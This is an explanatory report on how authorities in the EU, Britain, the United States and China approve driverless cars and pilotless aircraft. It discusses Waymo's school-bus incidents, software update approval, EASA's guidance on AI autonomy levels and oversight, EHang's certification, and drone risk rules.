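The European Union already has a type approval for driverless vehicles, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers specific uses, such as taxis and shuttles in a defined area, and requires a safety management system and in-service reporting, much as the UN rules do. Member states still decide where the vehicles may operate. Unlike the UN draft, the regulation includes an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation.

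A manufacturer may register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type in the Union per year. If it registered all of them in January and each drove 2,400 hours that year, the fleet would drive 3.6 million hours and, at the indicative limit, cause about 0.36 deaths. A year without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about eight times the limit. The cap limits how much harm a bad system can do, but the first year's record cannot show whether the system meets the limit.

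In March 2026 the European Commission lifted the cap for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these cars to 30 km/h and has many more concrete tests than the UN rules. Testers place an object in the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and just after the top of a ramp. The car must avoid hitting anything in its path or crossing it, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Regulators can rely more on tests here because car parks are small and fairly predictable, and traffic in them is slow.

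Even so, the definition of the test object is flawed. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with a larger dummy and pass every time. An alert authority would refuse such a specification, but the definition does not require it to.

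### Britain

Britain adds a step after type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must act as the vehicle's *authorised self-driving entity*. It must be of good repute and financially sound, and it remains responsible for how the vehicle drives after the sale. The Act also provides for a licensed operator for journeys when nobody on board is in charge.

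If the vehicle needs someone on board who can take over, that person is the *user-in-charge*. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the system is engaged, but must respond to a request to take over.

The Act deals with trust in the manufacturer more directly than the UN rules do. Withholding safety information from the government, or giving it false information, can be a criminal offence, and government inspectors can investigate incidents. How well this will work is not yet known. In 2025 the government aimed to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, and in 2026 it was still consulting on the safety principles. In *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to make deployment in Britain easier. A vehicle with UN approval would still need authorisation under the Act.

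### The United States

Self-certification applies to driverless cars too, and none of the federal safety standards covers the driving software. Waymo could therefore build its fleet from converted production cars, which still have a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. A car without a driver's controls is harder to certify because the standards were written for cars with human drivers. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control.

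NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 of these standards apply to unusual designs. The agency has amended the crash-protection standards, and in 2025 it announced plans to change several others. Meanwhile, a manufacturer can apply for an exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2025, NHTSA also opened a separate exemption programme, for research and demonstrations, to American-built vehicles. Zoox, whose taxi has no steering wheel, received the first exemption under it that August.

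The UN approach does not fit easily into this system. Federal law requires safety standards to be objective, so that a test can show whether a car complies, but no single test can show that a car poses no unreasonable risk. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, and will take comments until the end of July 2027. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. Sidley reports that the bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace the current state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

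For now, some states require their own permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deploying cars commercially. The state's utilities commission licenses paid passenger services. These permits give the state continuing control. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the dragging, and CBS News reported in 2026 that the agency had blocked Waymo's taxis from freeways after incidents in construction zones.

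Even a protective order can have side effects. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains a set of proposed rules, points out that when a car is diverted from a freeway, the alternative route may be outside its operational design domain (ODD). The car may then have to move to a minimal risk condition instead of taking that route.

### China, and who answers for a crash

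China's representative told the UN drafters that the country was preparing national rules based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 cars, each for particular roads and up to a set speed. Driverless taxis operate under local permits.

The UN rules do not settle who pays after a crash. National and local laws do, and they give quite different answers:

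| Place | Who compensates the injured person | Who answers to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | National law decides. In Germany the vehicle's keeper is liable without fault and must be insured, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defect | The manufacturer, as holder of the type approval |
| Britain | The insurer, which can then claim from whoever was responsible | The authorised self-driving entity, and the licensed operator if nobody is in charge on board |
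| United States | State law decides, mostly through claims for negligence or defective products | The manufacturer for defects, and the permit holder where a state requires a permit |
| China | Local rules vary. In Shenzhen the owner or manager of a car with no driver pays first and can then claim from the manufacturer | The manufacturer or operator that holds the permit |

Under the British and German systems, an injured pedestrian need not prove what went wrong inside a neural network. Someone who sues an American manufacturer for a defective product may need expert witnesses and access to the company's data. From December 2026, new European rules on defective products will expressly cover software and let courts presume a defect in some cases where the technical proof is excessively difficult.

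A police officer who stops a driverless car for a traffic offence has no driver to fine. Since July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice is more a form of independent in-service reporting than a punishment.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that its bus cameras had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo said it had updated its software.

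Waymo issued a recall in December for about 3,000 vehicles, though it had already installed the new software on all of them in November. Austin still recorded further passes in December and January, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. At least one of the later cases involved the remote worker's wrong answer that Senator Markey's office has cited, so correcting the driving software alone could not have prevented it.

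Waymo's own monitoring may have caught some of these events, but the public case began with footage from other people's cameras. Federal reporting rules would not have revealed the events, because those rules concern crashes and the cars had not hit anyone. NHTSA has since sought to renew the rules in a lighter form that it says "sharpened the focus on safety critical information". The UN rules are broader and cover safety-relevant events as well as crashes, but a manufacturer still has to notice an event before it can report it. If the software fails to recognise a stop arm, it may record the event as a normal drive past a large parked vehicle.

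Common safety indicators have the same weakness. In October 2026 the European Commission presented the drafting group with a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American record of human driving. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Neither measure would pick out a car that passes a school bus slowly and with plenty of room. To catch that, someone has to think of school buses in advance or compare the cars' records with an outside source, such as the buses' cameras.

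The outside monitoring caught the problem before a child was hurt, and within weeks it showed that the first fix had failed. But it depended on luck, because few other road users have cameras that record every vehicle breaking a particular rule. Nobody would have had a similar count, for example, of the cars that failed to yield to pedestrians at crossings.

### Approving software updates

The school-bus correction reached the whole fleet through an over-the-air software update, as most changes to driverless cars do. UN Regulation 156 sets the procedure for such updates in countries that use UN type approval. The manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates, and before releasing one it must determine whether the change affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the authority must extend the approval first, possibly after new tests. Otherwise the manufacturer can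 release the update without asking the authority.

This works well for an entertainment system and reasonably well for a change to the brakes. It is much harder to apply to driving software, because almost any change, especially retraining, might affect the behaviour that the authority approved. The UN drafters have listed thresholds for system updates as future work.

The Netherlands has proposed a different solution in a paper for an October 2026 meeting. A manufacturer would run an audited *AI management system* covering its data, training, testing and control of changes, so each new version of a model would not need approval. This would be much easier for the authorities and for companies that update their software every few weeks. But critics already question the trust placed in the safety case for one version, and the proposal would extend that trust to all later versions.

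American manufacturers generally need no federal approval for an update. California requires a company to get approval before expanding its ODD, for example to new areas or higher speeds, but not for every software release. In Britain, the authorised self-driving entity must ensure that the vehicle still meets the conditions of its authorisation after each change.

Requiring approval before every update would delay fixes as well as faulty changes. If Waymo had needed permission for its November update, its cars would have kept passing school buses with the old software during the review. An authority could instead let companies release urgent fixes immediately and require them to show soon afterwards that the fixes work. For the school buses, Waymo could have shown this by replaying all the passes Austin had recorded with the new software, followed by a count of new passes from the same cameras.

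## Approving aircraft with no pilot on board

Waymo could correct its school-bus software across a whole fleet within weeks, but aircraft makers can rarely update theirs that fast. *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* (Rivera and Dietrich, 2020) contrasts cars that receive updates every couple of weeks with aircraft, whose software often takes years and millions of dollars to certify. Rivera and Dietrich still consider a driverless car harder to build in many respects, because the sky has no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic signs.

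Pilotless aircraft also face obstacles that faster paperwork would not remove. International law requires each flight to have a pilot in command, and an aircraft in difficulty cannot pull over and stop as a car can. No accepted method yet provides the level of assurance needed to use trained models for an aircraft's most critical functions.

### The pilot in command

Under Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, a pilotless aircraft needs a country's special authorisation to fly over its territory. Article 32 requires pilots on international flights to hold a licence. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adds rules of the air that give each flight a *pilot in command*. This person has final authority over the aircraft and must make sure that the flight follows the rules, "whether manipulating the controls or not", so they remain responsible when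 the autopilot is on.

ICAO has dealt with larger drones by moving the pilot to the ground. Its standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft, due to apply from November 2026, keep a licensed remote pilot in command. The standards are not meant for what ICAO calls *autonomous aircraft*, which do not allow a pilot to intervene in the flight.

A government has more freedom within its own borders, but most national laws also require a pilot in command. That person makes decisions during the flight and is responsible for them afterwards. Lawmakers can fairly easily make a company responsible instead, as Britain has done for self-driving cars, but reassigning the decisions is harder because someone or something has to make them in the air. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong asks how an air taxi that can calculate a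 new route would have the authority to take it. Lawmakers would have to specify, for example, whether the software may enter closed airspace to avoid a storm.

EASA has not settled who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation either. In its September 2026 conference paper, it suggests this as one of the questions authorities could put to applicants. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person's role has to be realistic in abnormal conditions.

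### An aircraft has to land somewhere

A car that has lost track of its surroundings can usually stop, although the Cruise and San Francisco cases show that stopping can cause harm. Rivera and Dietrich point out that many electric air taxis use so much energy hovering that waiting in the air is also a poor option.

The fallback therefore depends on where the aircraft can land. An air taxi that flies at 130 km/h with enough reserve energy for five minutes of flight can reach a landing site about 11 kilometres away in still air, but only 7.5 kilometres away against a 40 km/h headwind. Landing also uses some of that energy, which shortens both distances. The operator has to make sure that a usable site, not occupied by another aircraft, is within reach from every point on the route.

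Rivera and Dietrich describe such a fallback. If a vision system cannot confirm that an unprepared landing area is safe, a simpler system flies an instrument approach to a known helipad or runway. The simpler system has no learned components, but it can only be used where a prepared site is available. A designer can avoid some of the hardest perception problems by limiting the aircraft to flights between prepared sites, though it will then serve fewer places.

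Landing also has to work almost every time. When nobody on board can take over, losing the function that guides the landing is likely to be catastrophic, so that function needs design assurance level A, the highest. The first industry standard for trained components goes no higher than level C. Rivera and Dietrich add that an aircraft may become too expensive for its purpose if every autonomous function has to meet level A.

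### EASA's guidance on advanced automation

In 2023, EASA's artificial intelligence roadmap still listed the certification of advanced automation as a question the agency had to address. EASA published its first detailed guidance on the subject on 3 June 2026, in Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper. EASA (2026) described this as the last Concept Paper planned under the roadmap and took comments until 12 August. In its conference paper a month later, the agency still called the issue "proposed".

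The new issue covers operations with a remote or absent human user, and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and *symbolic AI*. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes symbolic AI as drawing inferences from a base of logic or knowledge. For example, the software could infer that the aircraft must divert now if the base states that a runway is too short when wet, that it is raining there, and that the aircraft must land within 20 minutes. Engineers can read every statement in the base, which they cannot do with a network's weights, but a large base may lead to conclusions that none of them foresaw.

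*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters, explains how the levels work. It deals with EASA's general approach and does not list the individual objectives:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps someone perceive a situation or choose an action | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Chooses and carries out some actions | Oversees them and can override at any moment |
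| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Watches over it from a distance and steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Has no part in the operation |

These levels describe AI systems, so they do not apply to every pilotless aircraft. According to the same summary, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs in which people write every rule by hand. An aircraft flown entirely by such programs could carry passengers without a pilot and still fall outside the Concept Paper. It would come under the ordinary rules for software, and its makers would need to show that those rules deal adequately with the absence of a pilot.

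All applicants must characterise their AI and fully assess its safety, security and ethics. They must also assure the AI, design for its human users and contain the remaining risk, in a depth that depends on how critical the system is and how much authority it has. Issue 03 extends the measures for containing risk beyond the "black box" problem to automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight.

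The requirements for explanations to the user, for example, might change. At Level 3B nobody is watching the flight, so nobody would read an explanation written for a pilot, but engineers and accident investigators still need to find out why the system acted as it did. At Level 3A the explanation may have to be better than one written for a pilot, because the person who answers the alert has not been following the flight.

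### Replacing the person who watches

Issue 03 offers two substitutes for continuous human oversight, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. Under *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. This avoids asking someone to watch a reliable machine for hours, which people do badly. But the person can catch only the problems that the system detects.

If a system raises an alert in 80% of dangerous situations and a remote supervisor handles 95% of those alerts correctly, together they deal with 76% of the situations. Perfect staff would raise this to 80%, while a system that raised an alert in every dangerous situation would raise it to 95%. An applicant who wants safety credit for remote oversight therefore needs evidence about missed alerts at least as much as evidence about staff training. For example, a network that confidently mistakes a motorway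 for a runway would not raise an alert.

Under *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the aircraft in place of a human. This is similar to run-time assurance, and sharing sensors with the main system would weaken it in the same way. It is more ambitious, though, because a pilot watches for more than a few measurable limits. To make the oversight system emulate a pilot, its designers need a list of what pilots notice, including things that no rule mentions. A system that only checks altitude, position and energy is easier to verify, but it would replace only part of human oversight.

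Both ideas are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires that "natural persons", not machines, can effectively oversee high-risk systems. EASA has some flexibility because the Act applies to aviation indirectly. Under Article 108, lawmakers must take such requirements into account when they write aviation rules. EASA could argue that people oversee the aircraft by setting its limits, reviewing its flights and withdrawing it from service if necessary. That is a reasonable way to supervise a fleet, but it cannot help an aircraft already in trouble.

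### Credit for making flights safer

Regulators normally assess what happens when a system fails and give no credit for the accidents it prevents. EASA now proposes to recognise a *net safety benefit*. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that a dedicated EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step for an AI that demonstrably makes operations safer. The reduction would not be available for catastrophic failures, and no system's level could fall below a set minimum.

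This could matter a great deal if the limit of level C for trained components stays in place:

| Worst effect of a failure | Usual level | Level with the reduction | Open to a trained component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A | No |
| Hazardous | B | C | Yes, because of the reduction |
| Major | C | D, if the minimum allows it | Yes, with or without it |

The middle row would be a real opportunity for developers. It would not help with the functions that most need a substitute for the pilot, because many of their failures become catastrophic without a pilot.

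A developer can most easily show that automation has a benefit when the alternative is very bad, as with an emergency landing system that takes over when a lone pilot is unconscious. To claim a benefit from replacing a healthy crew, the developer would have to know how many accidents crews prevent, and airline records do not show that.

The Concept Paper also provides for *shadow operations*, in which a system runs on real flights without controlling them. Engineers could compare its choices with the crew's and collect data on rare conditions missing from the training data. However, by the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in ten million hours takes 30 million hours without a failure. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example would need ten years to fly that many. When the system and the crew disagree, engineers also have to simulate what would have happened if the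 aircraft had followed the software.

### The passenger aircraft that China certified

The Civil Aviation Administration of China issued a type certificate for EHang's EH216-S on 13 October 2023. The aircraft has sixteen propellers, two seats and no controls for its passengers. It flies along preset routes while staff supervise from the ground. China had no airworthiness rules for such a machine, so the authority published special conditions for it in 2022. These treat it as an unmanned aircraft system, which includes the ground station and the data link.

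In March 2025 the authority also issued operating certificates to an EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou and a joint venture in Hefei, which both planned to start with sightseeing flights. These flights suit this kind of automation because following a surveyed route back to the starting point requires few decisions. The operating company holds the certificate, and the passengers have no responsibility for the flight.

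The EH216-S shows that an authority can approve a passenger aircraft without a pilot on board. It is much weaker evidence that an authority can approve learned components, because public descriptions of the aircraft do not mention any in its flight controls, and following a preset route does not require them.

EHang reported more than 40,000 test flights before certification. Even if all of those flights had used the final design and none had suffered a dangerous failure, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about one in 13,000 flights, or one in 4,400 hours at 20 minutes a flight. The rest of the case for safety has to come from design features such as spare propellers and duplicated computers. Outsiders can read the special conditions but not the company's full evidence that it met them, so they cannot judge how strong that case is.

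Aviation authorities elsewhere do not have to accept an aircraft that China has certified. Europe's rules for flying air taxis developed from an EASA proposal that covered only manned aircraft of this type. An operator who wanted to fly the EH216-S in Europe with passengers and no pilot would need rules that were not in that proposal.

### Two American routes

Wisk, a subsidiary of Boeing, wants American certification for a four-passenger air taxi that has never had a pilot's seat. Rivera and Dietrich predicted in 2020 that going straight to autonomy would probably delay Wisk's approval. Wisk's current model first flew in December 2025, without passengers and without a type certificate. Reliable Robotics is automating taxiing, take-off, flight and landing on an existing cargo and passenger aeroplane, the Cessna Caravan. The FAA accepted its certification plan in 2023, and later that year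 the company flew a Caravan with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised.

An accepted plan settles how a company intends to show compliance, but does not mean that it has done so. The two projects differ in what they would have to show:

| | Wisk | Reliable Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | New electric design | Certified aeroplane with added automation |
| First commercial use | Passengers, with no pilot on board | Pilot on board while the automation flies |
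| Learned safety functions | The company describes decisions based on logic and written procedures | The company presents its system as conventional automation |
| Who is in charge | Supervisors on the ground, under operating rules still to be settled | The pilot on board at first, and a remote pilot later |

The third row is based on the companies' own descriptions. A certification basis would be better evidence, but even that may not specify which programming technique each function uses.

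Reliable Robotics can collect flight data with a pilot on board to correct mistakes, and can start with cargo. As in road tests with a safety driver, it then has to work out what the automation would have done each time the pilot took over. Wisk has no such pilot to rely on, even unintentionally, so its designers have to account for every pilot duty from the beginning. But they also have less opportunity to discover any they missed before the aircraft carries people.

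### Why small drones can take another path

A delivery drone has nobody on board, and most of its crashes hurt no one. Authorities can therefore approve the particular operation and allow a much higher failure rate. Europe does this for its *specific* category of drone flights, which are too risky to allow without permission but not risky enough to need full certification.

The main tool is the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules* (2026) reports that EASA introduced version 2.5 in September 2025. The operator first works out the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, then assesses the risk of meeting other aircraft. Together, the two risks give a level from I to VI, which determines how much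 evidence the operator needs about the drone, the staff and the procedures.

The reasoning can be written as

*deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × deaths per loss of control*

SORA aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. If one loss of control in 1,000 would kill somebody, the drone may go out of control once in 1,000 hours. If it flies over ten times as many people, it has to be ten times as reliable. These are the results for a drone up to three metres across, flying at no more than 35 metres per second where it should seldom meet other aircraft, before any credit for a parachute or similar protection:

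| People per square kilometre | SORA level | Approximate limit on losses of control | Clean hours needed under the rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | II | One in 100 hours | 300 |
| 5 to 50 | III | One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| 50 to 500 | IV | One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 500 to 5,000 | V | One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | VI | One in a million hours | 3 million |

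Ten drones that each fly ten hours a day can complete the 3,000 hours for level III in a month. The hours in the last row would take them 82 years. Direct testing works at the lower levels because so few people are on the ground below, so the result does not apply when the operator starts flying over a town.

The national authority assesses the operator's safety case and issues the authorisation. EASA notes that the authority may accept only part of a submission. At level III, the designer can declare that the drone meets the design objectives. EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS* sets out how to do this. At levels V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate.

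European law is also unusually explicit about flights without a remote pilot. In the specific category, an operator must normally name a pilot for each flight. For an autonomous operation, it must instead ensure that its procedures allocate the pilot's duties properly throughout the flight. This settles who is in charge for small drones, but the operator must still show that a machine or an employee can perform each duty.

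None of this helps much with air taxis. With two passengers on board, nearly every loss of control could kill both of them, even over empty land. The second term in the equation is then close to two instead of one in 1,000, and the aircraft must be reliable enough to make up the whole difference. European rules therefore put carrying people in the *certified* category, outside SORA.

### Moving responsibility to the operating company

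In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. American operators had mostly depended on individual waivers and exemptions for such flights. The proposal covers unmanned aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), generally flying below 400 feet, for work such as deliveries, surveys and crop spraying, but not for carrying people.

The FAA would not require a licensed pilot. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the overall safety of the company's flights, and *flight coordinators* would oversee the aircraft and step in when needed. The company would need a permit or, for riskier operations, a more demanding certificate. The manufacturer would declare that the drone meets FAA-accepted industry consensus standards and would not need a type certificate. A final rule may differ.

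Holding the company responsible, rather than an individual pilot, suits how drone delivery works. Delivery drones aren't flown by hand, and a pilot's licence is poor evidence that someone can manage thirty of them. The company also controls staffing, maintenance and updates, which no individual pilot could be responsible for. But the reliability of a declaration of compliance depends heavily on the manufacturer's honesty and on the quality of the standards, which manufacturers help to write. The FAA would need to inspect companies regularly and examine what goes wrong in service.

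One part of the proposal may implicitly bring back a human backstop. A drone would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position, but in many areas it would have priority over those that do not. The pilot of a small aeroplane without such equipment would then have a duty to avoid the drone, although ASSURE's simulations had to account for the fact that such pilots can seldom see one. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots in the United States, opposed the change. Requiring every aircraft to broadcast would solve much of the problem, but people who gain nothing from the drones would have to pay for it. Regulators could instead require drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast. This would put the work on drone operators, who would need heavier and more expensive equipment.

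### Conventional automation, modest learning, or patience

Hand-written automation with a remote pilot in command needs the fewest new methods for larger aircraft. Developers can assure such software to level A under DO-178C, and the remote pilot satisfies the law. But conventional software handles only what its designers described. It can follow a route and land by instruments, but it may miss a deer on the runway. A developer might rely on the remote pilot to see the deer on a video link. Rivera and Dietrich argue that building automation to hand control back to a person when something fails defeats its purpose and weakens its safety case. Their objection is sound if the aircraft needs a prompt answer, but it has less force if the remote pilot only approves a change of destination and the aircraft can land safely without a reply.

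EASA allows learning only where a mistake does limited harm, an initial limit it told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* it had set deliberately. The first approvals are likely to be modest. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names a system that warns pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by one that detects other traffic. Both can be used in service while a pilot makes the decisions. An authority learns from them how to judge data sets and how often models behave in ways their makers didn't expect.

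Using a system to advise pilots does not gradually qualify it for pilotless flight. A traffic detector that misses one aircraft in 50 may help a pilot who is also looking out, but it would be unacceptable as the only means of detecting traffic, and no number of advisory flights would make it a level A component.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, wants even stricter limits. In comments to Halldale, it said that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It fears that, at the edge of its design domain, AI may stop giving answers or invent them without alerting the user. Pilots have jobs at stake, but the network in the lamp trial did make confident mistakes of the kind the association fears.

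The association also wants authorities to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. These two demands are in tension, because if a learned system met the standard for a level A function, being AI would be a poor reason to deny it authority. The association's better argument is that nobody can currently show that a learned system meets that standard, and it limits its warning to the technology's present maturity.

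*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review that gives some support for caution. The review found no single certification method sufficient for machine learning at every level of criticality. Formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictions on the architecture each satisfied only some of the objectives. The methods could still be combined, but this would need a separate argument that they do not all miss the same objectives.

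The wait could be long. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. Progress in AI may make those dates look too late, but making models more capable does not by itself produce a way to assure them. Delay also leaves some people without a backup that automation could provide, such as the passengers of a lone pilot who falls ill.

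On present evidence, the easiest of these options to defend is using conventional automation for cargo flights over thinly populated land, with learned functions only advising. Regulators could see how the aircraft handle lost links, bad weather and busy airports without putting passengers at risk. People on the ground and in other aircraft would still be at risk, so the aircraft would still need detect-and-avoid. The operator would also have to test what happens when the remote pilot does not respond, because an aircraft that then needs a person to find it a runway still relies on a human backstop on the ground.
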